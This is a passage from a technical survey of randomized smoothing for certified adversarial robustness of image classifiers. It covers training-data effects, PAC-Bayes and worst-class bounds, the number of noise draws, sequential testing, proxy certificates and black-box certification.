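The additional data added 7 or 8 points at radius 0.25 but made almost no difference at radius 1 and above. One would expect this if most errors at large radii are ones that no amount of data can remove, as in the Markov bound for Gaussian noise, where the term without $m$ grows quickly with $r/\sigma$. The experiment does not prove this, since a larger network or longer training might have made better use of the data.

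In both papers, a better training method helped more than additional data. At radius 0.5, Salman and colleagues gained 15 points from the perturbations using only the original 50,000 images, and at most 5 more from the additional data. Carmon and colleagues gained 13 points at the same radius by switching from plain noisy training to their penalty on the same images, though ordinary accuracy fell by about 3 points. A learner already close to the best classifier in its class could not have gained this much from the same data, so sample size was not the only limit on those early networks.

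Training with noise also seems to overfit less than adversarial training. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 until it withstood attacks on essentially all of its training images. On new images, its accuracy was 87% without attacks and 47% under attack. Carmon and colleagues also saw overfitting when they trained adversarially on 50,000 images, but not when they trained with noise. Schmidt and colleagues also varied the training set size on three image collections and found that accuracy under attack required many more images than ordinary accuracy. Those experiments did not use smoothing or certificates.

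### Pretrained networks and generated images

More recent smoothed classifiers often reuse large networks that others have trained. Carlini and colleagues, for example, pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, and then through an ordinary classifier. A diffusion model can learn from images without labels, so this is another way to use unlabelled data. For CIFAR-10, the diffusion model has 50 million parameters and the classifier has 87 million. For ImageNet, they have 552 million and 305 million.

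*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, from December 2025, reports results for this method and for its own, which chooses the noise level for each input. Here they are beside the figures from 2019, in per cent:

| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.75 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy training, 2019 | 43 | 32 | 49 | 19 |
| Perturbed noisy training, 2019 | 58 | 48 | 56 | 28 |
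| The same with additional data, 2019 | 63 | 52 | not tested | not tested |
| Pretrained denoiser and classifier | 57 | 38 | 64 | 24 |
| Denoiser with a noise level for each input, 2025 | 45 | 34 | 61 | 17 |

The first four rows use the best noise level for each radius, while the last row is a single system used at every radius. On ImageNet at the small radius, the pretrained networks do best, certifying 8 points more than the 2019 network. At radius 2 and on CIFAR-10, the older adversarial training still does better. Part of that difference comes from certification, since the 2025 figures use 10,000 noise draws per image and the 2019 figures mostly use 100,000. Further training on noisy images is also known to improve this method, but the pretrained classifier in the table received none.

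The comparison does not show what the additional data contributed, because the pretrained systems differ from the 2019 networks in size and design as well as in training images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* varies the amount of training data only for the small network that picks the noise level. Training that network on about a fifth of the images hardly affected the results.

Generated images are another source of data. In *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) started from a network trained on 50 million images generated by a diffusion model to resemble Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with 200 categories. It certified 48.6% of test images at radius 0.05 and 37.2% at radius 0.15. They did not train the same network without the generated images, so their benefit is unknown.

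None of the 2025 experiments isolates the effect of training-set size on a smoothed classifier. The best evidence still comes from Carmon and colleagues, whose comparisons keep the network and training method fixed. However, it covers only one noise level and two datasets of small images, so it cannot show how many images an ImageNet classifier needs to reach a given certified accuracy.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for smoothed networks

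Theory could fill this gap with a bound for the network that training produced, instead of for the worst network in a class. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in 1999, are of this kind and apply to classifiers with random weights. Before seeing any data, one chooses a prior $P$, a probability distribution over the weights. After training, one chooses a posterior $Q$, for instance the trained weights $w$ plus Gaussian noise. The bound on the average error of networks drawn from $Q$ is their average training error plus a term that grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, a measure of how much $Q$ differs from $P$. The divergence is large if training had to move the weights far or set them very precisely.

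Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, apply this to a vote in which both the weights and the input are random. Each voter is the network with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on its weights, and it labels a copy of the input with independent noise of the same size. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of this vote is at most

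$$\hat L_\kappa + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(6m/\delta)}{m-1}}.$$

Here $\hat L_\kappa$ is the training error when a voter counts as right only if the correct label's score exceeds every other score by more than a margin $\kappa$. The bound requires that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes no output of the network by more than $\kappa/8$ on any input.

With $m = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the divergence must be below 16 for the last term to be below 10 percentage points. If the prior is Gaussian noise around zero with the same $\sigma$, the divergence is $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so the trained weight vector can be at most $5.6\sigma$ long. In a network with a million weights, the noise vector is about $1{,}000\sigma$ long. The network would have to perform almost the same after noise about 180 times as long as its weight vector is added.

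How much noise a network can take depends on the spectral norms of its layers. The spectral norm $\|W_i\|_2$ is the largest factor by which layer $i$ can stretch an input, and the product of these norms limits how far a disturbance can grow on its way through the network. For a network with $L$ layers of $k$ units and inputs of length at most $B$, the largest noise that the proof allows is approximately

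$$\sigma \approx \frac{\kappa}{256\,L\,B\,\sqrt{k\ln(8Lk)}\;\prod_i\|W_i\|_2^{(L-1)/L}},$$

when this is small. Smaller spectral norms allow more noise. More noise reduces the divergence, which tightens the bound on the error, and it also increases the certified radius, which is proportional to $\sigma$.

The theorem does not bound the certified error at a fixed radius $r$. Such a bound would also require knowing how many inputs have a large enough radius. Jin, Yi and Huang prove that their bound still holds when an adversary moves each input anywhere within that input's own certified radius. But the prediction cannot change within that radius, so this adversary never causes a new error, and the bound is the same as without one. An input whose vote is nearly tied has a radius close to zero and still counts as robust if its predicted label is right.

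The certificate itself could be larger. Jin, Yi and Huang use

$$\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln\!\Big(1-\big(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B}\big)^2\Big)},$$

which for $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$ is $1.80\sigma$. The certificate of Cohen and colleagues gives $2.33\sigma$ for the same vote, and it applies here too. For any fixed input, the share of random weights that choose a given label is a number between 0 and 1, and the slope proof of Salman and colleagues covers classifiers with such outputs.

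A numerical example shows that the bound is not informative. Suppose a network has three layers of 100 units, each layer has spectral norm 1, and the inputs are images of handwritten digits whose pixel vectors have length at most 10. If the margin is also 10, which is close to the largest possible, the formula allows $\sigma \approx 0.00005$. A vote of 99% certifies a radius of about 0.00008, a fiftieth of the smallest change to one pixel in an 8-bit image. Even if every layer has the smallest Frobenius norm compatible with its spectral norm, the divergence is about 700 million, and getting the last term below 10 percentage points would take about a trillion training images.

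In their experiments, Jin, Yi and Huang choose the largest noise that lowers accuracy by about 2 points on handwritten digits, or about 5 points on other images, instead of using this $\sigma$. They use the theorem only to justify keeping the spectral norms small during training.

Computing the spectral norm of every layer is slow, so Jin, Yi and Huang penalize a related quantity that is faster to measure. The spectral norm of a matrix is small if its rows are short and point in different directions. Ordinary training already keeps the rows short. To measure the directions, they remove the nonlinear steps from the network, which turns it into a single matrix, and send Gaussian noise through it. The correlation between two outputs then equals the cosine of the angle between the two matching rows. Penalizing these correlations once per pass through the data slowed training by 0.5% to 3.3%.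 In small networks, the penalty clearly reduced the product of the spectral norms. Certified radii increased on all four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though Jin, Yi and Huang call the increase modest.

### A bound for the worst class

Mohapatra and colleagues found that smoothing harms some classes much more than others, which an average error can hide. Jin, Huang and colleagues therefore bound the error on the worst class. Their smoothed classifier has fixed weights and noisy inputs, as usual, and random weights appear only in the proof.

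The bound uses the confusion matrix, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share of class $j$ that the classifier labels $i$. The diagonal is set to zero, so column $j$ sums to the error on class $j$. With $K$ classes, the largest column sum is at most $\sqrt K$ times the largest singular value of the matrix, which the paper calls its principal eigenvalue. The worst-class error is therefore at most $\sqrt K$ times the largest singular value measured on the training set, plus a term that depends on the network and the data.

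In 10,000 simulations with random confusion matrices, the factor was close to 1. But random matrices spread the errors over all classes, and the more worrying case is when errors are concentrated in one class. If a classifier with ten classes makes mistakes on only one of them, and spreads these evenly over the other nine labels, the largest singular value is a third of the error on that class, so the factor is 3.

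The remaining term depends on the number of training images in the smallest class, $m_{\min}$, and is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{(m_{\min}-8K)\,\kappa^2}\Big(\Psi + \ln\frac{L\,m_{\min}}{\delta}\Big)},$$

where $\Psi$ grows with the product of the squared spectral norms. For the small digit network above, $\Psi$ is about 1.5 million, and the term falls below 10 percentage points at about 15 million images per class, ignoring constants. The standard collection of handwritten digits has about 6,000 per class. For the Tiny-ImageNet training set, with 500 images in each of 200 classes, $m_{\min} - 8K$ is negative and the bound does not exist.

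As before, the bound is only a guide to what to penalize. After each pass through the data, Jin, Huang and colleagues compute the smoothed classifier's confusion matrix from 100 noise draws per image and measure how strongly each entry affects the matrix's largest singular value. They then give more weight to training examples that belong to the most influential entries.

On CIFAR-10, ten further passes with this method improved the worst class in nearly every comparison and barely changed overall accuracy. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a network by Cohen and colleagues, worst-class certified accuracy at radius 0.25 rose from 32% to 42%, while overall certified accuracy stayed at 60%. Four earlier methods for evening out robust accuracy across classes reached between 32% and 36% on the worst class. Each class had only 50 test images, so the 10-point gain amounts to five images, and the standard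 error of each worst-class figure is about 7 points. The individual gains are therefore uncertain, and the evidence for the method is their consistency across comparisons.

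## Issuing the certificate: noise draws, queries and test points

With only 50 test images per class, the choice of images can decide which method looks better. Each certificate also depends on chance. The radius formula uses the share of an image's noisy copies that the neural network labels correctly, and because nobody can compute this share exactly, it has to be estimated from a finite number of noise draws. More training data does not remove this step. Even if the base classifier labels every noisy copy correctly, the number of draws limits the radius that can be certified.

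### From noise draws to a radius

Cohen and colleagues certify an input $x$ in four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of $x$ and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Run it on $n = 100{,}000$ fresh noisy copies and count the number $k$ that get the guessed label.
3. Compute a lower bound $\underline p$ on the share of all possible noisy copies that would get this label. The bound may exceed the true share with probability at most $\alpha = 0.001$.
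4. If $\underline p > 1/2$, return the label with the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)$. Otherwise abstain.

The lower bound is the one that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It is the share $p$ for which a count of $k$ or more would have probability exactly $\alpha$:

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Binomial}(n, p) \ge k\big] = \alpha.$$

Any true share below the bound would make such a high count even less likely. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies get the label, the bound is 0.989 and the certified radius is $2.29\sigma$. Knowing that the true share was exactly 0.99 would raise the radius to $2.33\sigma$.

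If the first step picks a label that does not win the vote, the algorithm abstains with probability at least 99.9%, because that label's true share is at most one half. The second step uses fresh draws because a label may have come first among the original 100 partly by luck. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) gives a version that picks and counts the label on the same draws. A short calculation shows that reusing the draws can at most double the risk of a false certificate, to 0.2%.

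A user who wants only the label needs far fewer draws. With 100 draws per ImageNet image, which took 0.15 seconds, the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues returned the right label for 65% of images and abstained on 12%. An adversary can raise the abstention rate by moving the input to the edge of the certified radius, where the winning label may have barely more than half of the vote, too small a lead for 100 draws to confirm. The radius must shrink by $0.25\sigma$ to guarantee the label at least 60% of the vote at every point within it.

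### Why more draws help so slowly

The table gives the certified radius for $\alpha = 0.001$ when all the noisy copies get the same label and when 99% of them do.

| Noise draws $n$ | All copies agree | 99% of copies agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.50\sigma$ | $1.35\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | $2.46\sigma$ | $1.98\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | $3.20\sigma$ | $2.21\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | $3.81\sigma$ | $2.29\sigma$ |
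| 1,000,000 | $4.35\sigma$ | $2.31\sigma$ |
| unlimited | no limit | $2.33\sigma$ |

In the right-hand column, the base classifier's errors limit the radius, so going beyond 10,000 draws adds little. In the middle column, only the number of draws limits it. If all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound $\underline p$ satisfies $\underline p^{\,n} = \alpha$, which allows an error rate of up to about $\ln(1/\alpha)/n = 6.9/n$. The certified radius is the distance at which the Gaussian tail has this probability. Since the tail shrinks roughly like $e^{-t^2/2}$, the radius grows only like the square root of $\log n$.

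Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ takes about 100,000 draws, but their formula gives about 218,000. A radius of $5\sigma$ takes 24 million draws, or more than seven hours per ImageNet image at their speed, and $6\sigma$ takes seven billion, or about three months. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the largest radius they could certify was 1.91, and they certified 29% of ImageNet images at radius 1.5 but none at radius 2. The practical way to reach larger radii is to increase $\sigma$ and accept lower accuracy.

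The slow growth also means that one can save many draws without losing much radius. For a CIFAR-10 network with $\sigma = 0.5$, Seferis and colleagues measured an average radius of 0.501 with 10,000 draws, 0.430 with 1,000 and 0.276 with 100. They also derived a rule of thumb for the share of the ideal average radius that remains after $n$ draws, which for $\alpha = 0.001$ is about

$$1 - \frac{5.1}{\sqrt n}.$$

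This gives 95%, 84% and 49% for the three cases. The hundredfold saving in the paper's title therefore reduces the average radius by about half. The rule assumes that vote shares are high but not too close to 1, and it fails for unanimous votes, whose radius keeps growing with $n$. The average also hides the upper limit on each image's radius. With 1,000 draws and $\sigma = 0.5$, no image can have a certified radius above 1.23, however robust the classifier is around that image.

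### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Most papers report only whether the radius at each image exceeds some fixed $r$, and this often takes few draws to establish. For example, if 99% of the noisy copies get the right label, a few dozen draws are enough to show that the share is above 69%, which a radius of $0.5\sigma$ requires. But one cannot compute a Clopper-Pearson bound after every draw and stop once it is high enough, because each check has its own chance of error, and with enough checks a false certificate becomes likely.

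*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) solves this with confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold simultaneously after every draw. One construction computes a new bound only when the number of draws reaches a power of two, and allows the $k$-th bound an error probability of $\alpha/(k(k+1))$. These probabilities add up to at most $\alpha$, however long sampling continues.

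The other construction uses an imaginary betting game. To test whether the guessed label's true share is $p$, a player bets on the label of each new noisy copy. A bet on the guessed label pays $1/p$ times the stake, and a bet against it pays $1/(1-p)$ times the stake. If the true share is $p$, the game is fair, and a player who starts with 1 euro has at most one chance in a thousand of ever reaching 1,000 euros. A player who reaches 1,000 euros can therefore reject $p$. The one-in-a-thousand limit covers the entire game, so the player may stop at any moment.

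If the true share is $q$, a player who knew it would stake a share $q$ of the money on the label and the rest against it. The logarithm of the player's wealth would then grow on average by

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

per draw. For $p = 0.69$ and $q = 0.99$ this is 0.32, and the player reaches 1,000 euros after about 22 draws. For $q = 0.70$ it takes about 29,000 draws. A real player does not know $q$ and uses a running estimate, which takes somewhat longer.

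On CIFAR-10 networks with $\sigma = 1$, Voráček compared the betting method with an earlier method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries 100 draws, then 1,000, and so on. The table shows the average number of draws per image for two separately trained networks.

| Radius | First network, earlier method | First network, betting | Second network, earlier method | Second network, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
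| 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 | 4,150 | 2,206 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 | 2,266 | 1,665 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,130 | 4,760 | 3,932 |

Betting reduced the number of draws by 17% to 73%, depending on the radius and the network. It needed 25 to 190 times fewer draws than a fixed sample of 100,000. But it only tests whether the radius exceeds a value chosen in advance.

Voráček also improves the Clopper-Pearson bound itself. A count can take only $n + 1$ values, so for most true shares the ordinary bound fails less often than $\alpha$ allows. Using a random number between 0 and 1 in the calculation makes the failure probability exactly $\alpha$, and Voráček proves that no other valid bound is tighter. The gain is small when $n$ is large. After 100,000 unanimous draws, the typical radius rises from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.84\sigma$. One time in a thousand, the new formula responds to a unanimous vote with a lower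 bound of 1, and therefore an unlimited radius. This is statistically valid because the method is allowed to fail one time in a thousand, but a user who received such a certificate should not rely on it.

### A fast method that does not certify the vote

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace the noise draws with an approximation. They run the network only on the clean input and treat the network as linear near that input, so Gaussian noise on the input produces Gaussian noise on the label scores. They approximate the label probabilities by a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. They then draw 100,000 samples from it, which requires no further runs of the network, and put the winning label's share into the usual Clopper-Pearson bound and radius formula.

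This takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, it took 1.4 seconds instead of 691 for one of the networks. But the Clopper-Pearson bound now accounts only for the error in sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, not for the difference between that distribution and the network's actual labels on noisy copies. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet step is accurate when the scores vary little, but the radius they report does not account for the error from that step or from treating the network as linear.

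Their own results suggest that the error is large. With a network trained without noise, at $\sigma = 0.5$, ordinary smoothing found a majority for the correct label on only 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images, while their method reported one on 85.4%. So for at least 77% of the images, their method reported a majority that was not found with 100,000 real noise draws. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues requires the real vote share, so these radii are unproven estimates.

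### Certificates that hold on average over inputs

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) also avoids most of the noise draws, but it states exactly what guarantee is lost. Its proxy certificate runs the network on one noisy copy of the input and accepts the prediction if the network's confidence in the label exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. The label still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies.

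The threshold comes from conformal risk control, a method that uses held-out data to keep the average rate of some error below a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is $\beta = 5\%$. One collects a few hundred unlabelled inputs of the kind the system will receive and runs the full certificate on each. An approval can be false only if the full certificate fails, so one counts the inputs that the proxy approves but the full certificate does not. With $N_c$ calibration inputs, $\lambda$ is the lowest threshold for which

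$$\frac{1 + \text{number approved without a full certificate}}{N_c + 1} \le \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\beta) - \frac r\sigma\Big).$$

The right-hand side is lower than $\beta$ because the adversary can also influence the approval. The proxy adds noise to the input, so its probability of approval changes only gradually as the input moves, as the vote does. If the average rate of false approvals is below the right-hand side on clean inputs, it stays below $\beta$ when the adversary moves each input by up to $r$.

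With this correction, larger radii require many more calibration inputs. At $r = 0.5\sigma$ the limit on clean inputs is 1.6%, which requires at least 62 calibration inputs. At $r = \sigma$ the limit is 0.41%, which requires at least 244. At $r = 2\sigma$ about 7,500 would be needed, and very few inputs would pass the proxy. In the experiments with an ImageNet network and $\sigma = 0.5$, calibration failed at radius 0.75.

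The savings are large at smaller radii. For the same network at radius 0.14, the full certificate used 2,000 runs per image and covered 70.1% of images, while the proxy used 51 runs and accepted 56.1%. Running the full certificate only on the images the proxy rejects covers 72.4%, with an average of 829 runs per image. The additional 2.3 points are images that the proxy accepted but the full certificate would not have covered. At radius 0.5 the proxy rejects three quarters of the images, so this combination saves only about a quarter of the runs.

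With the algorithm of Cohen and colleagues, the risk of a false certificate is at most 0.1% for every input, including one that an attacker has selected. A false certificate comes only from unlucky noise, so repeating the test with new noise would usually expose it. The proxy's 5% limit applies only to the average over inputs, so the proxy may be wrong about a particular image nearly every time, and new noise does not help. The 5% is also a share of all inputs, so if the proxy approves 56% of them, up to 9% of its approvals could be false.

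Zargarbashi and colleagues found that these errors fall unevenly across CIFAR-10 classes. At radius 0.12, 12% of the approved cat and deer images lacked a full certificate, compared with 4% of the approved ships. An attacker who submits only pictures of cats would therefore face a weaker defence than the average suggests. The guarantee does not cover this case because it assumes that clean inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs. It also holds only on average over calibration sets. With 500 calibration inputs and a limit of 3.0% on clean inputs, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points across calibration sets, so the rate for an individual set can easily exceed the limit.

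### How many test images

The Clopper-Pearson method also works for the third count, the number $N$ of test points, with images in place of noise draws. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 ImageNet images at radius 0.5, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 44.5% to 53.5%. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus one percentage point would take about 9,600 images, or 12 days of computing at 110 seconds per image.

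Each of the 500 certificates has at most a 0.1% risk of being false, so the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5, but the probability of at least one could be as high as 39%. For all 500 to hold together with probability 99.9%, one can set $\alpha$ to 0.001 divided by 500. This lowers the largest radius that 100,000 draws can certify only from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.65\sigma$, because the radius depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$.

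For the certified accuracy, a few false certificates hardly matter. Let $A$ be the true certified accuracy and $P$ the probability that the algorithm certifies the correct label on a random image. The algorithm can be wrong only on the images outside $A$, and on each of those with probability at most $\alpha$. Hence $P \le A + \alpha(1 - A)$, and

$$A \ge \frac{P - \alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$, this lowers the bottom of the interval by less than 0.1 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the choice of the 500 images. Cohen and colleagues give a correction for false certificates only. For these numbers, it shows that at least 48.0% of the 500 images are truly certified, with probability 99.9%. This bound applies only to those images, not to ImageNet as a whole.

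Choosing the best noise level on the same test images used to report the result makes that result look slightly better than it is. Cohen and colleagues compared three noise levels on ImageNet, and an interval that holds for all three at once raises the margin of error from about 4.5 to 5.5 percentage points.

### Certifying a classifier without changing it

All of these methods certify the smoothed classifier. A user may instead want to know whether an existing classifier is robust without smoothing, when they can only submit inputs and see the labels. The earlier example of a classifier with one bad point showed that determining this can be impossible with any finite number of queries.

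Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner introduced tolerance when they studied this problem in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). A tolerant certifier must never certify an input whose label changes within distance $r$, but it may refuse if the label changes within $(1+\gamma)r$. Tolerance makes certification possible for some classes.

To see why, suppose the user knows that the classifier divides the plane into two half-planes. The user draws a regular polygon around the ball of radius $r$ at $x$, with all its corners within $(1+\gamma)r$ of $x$, and queries $x$ and the corners. If they all have the same label, the whole polygon lies on one side of the dividing line, and so does the ball. If a corner has a different label from $x$, the label changes within $(1+\gamma)r$ of $x$, and the user may refuse. Eight corners are enough for $\gamma = 0.1$ and 23 for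 $\gamma = 0.01$. No fixed number is enough for $\gamma = 0$, because the line could pass arbitrarily close to the edge of the ball, and the thinner the sliver it might cut off, the more queries are needed to detect it.

A fixed set of corners does not work in high dimension. For handwritten digits with 784 pixels and $\gamma = 1$, it would need more than $10^{42}$ corners. Half-spaces need far fewer queries if each query is chosen based on earlier answers, because repeated bisection locates the boundary with a number of queries roughly proportional to $d$. Neither approach works for an arbitrary classifier, even with tolerance, because a single bad point may lie well within distance $r$ of $x$.

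Queries can certify half-spaces because the user knows something about the classifier's shape. Smoothing provides similar knowledge for any base classifier, because it limits how fast the vote share can change with distance. The number of noise draws then determines the tolerance $\gamma$. For an input with a true vote share of 99%, 1,000 draws certify a radius of $1.98\sigma$, compared with $2.33\sigma$ if the share were known exactly, so $\gamma = 0.18$. With 100,000 draws, $\gamma$ falls to 0.016.

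One can also draw a conclusion about nearly all inputs instead of certifying particular ones. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, do this by drawing random inputs from the data distribution and checking the robustness around each one with any suitable method. The number of inputs they need does not depend on the input dimension, the number of classes or how the classifier was trained.

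In the simplest case, all $N$ random inputs pass the check at radius $r$. If more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs had a robust radius below $r$, this would happen with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, 299 inputs are enough. But a single failure invalidates this guarantee, and on ImageNet about half the images fail at radius 0.5.

It is more useful to make a separate statement for each level of the classifier's confidence, such as "inputs with a confidence above 95% have a radius of at least 0.4". For each level, one takes the smallest radius among the test inputs at or above that level. These statements can all hold at once because the random inputs form a net, like the finite nets in the proof for RERM-and-Smooth. With high probability, they hit every region of the relevant kind that contains more than a share $\varepsilon$ of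 the data. By the standard theorem on nets, this takes an $N$ of order

$$\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Two test inputs determine each region, one by its confidence and the other by its radius, so $N$ test inputs give at most $N^2$ regions to rule out. It is therefore enough that $N^2(1-\varepsilon)^{N-2} \le \delta$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, about 1,800 inputs suffice.

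The difficult part is checking around each input. For a large network without smoothing, no exact check is feasible, and a search for adversarial examples can miss some. For a smoothed classifier, the algorithm of Cohen and colleagues can do the check, and its 0.1% failure rate barely changes $N$. Checking 299 images with 100,000 draws each takes about 30 million runs of the base classifier. The betting method would also work, since the simplest guarantee needs only one radius, fixed in advance. At the averages Voráček measured on CIFAR-10, this method would need 0.2 to 1.2 million runs.
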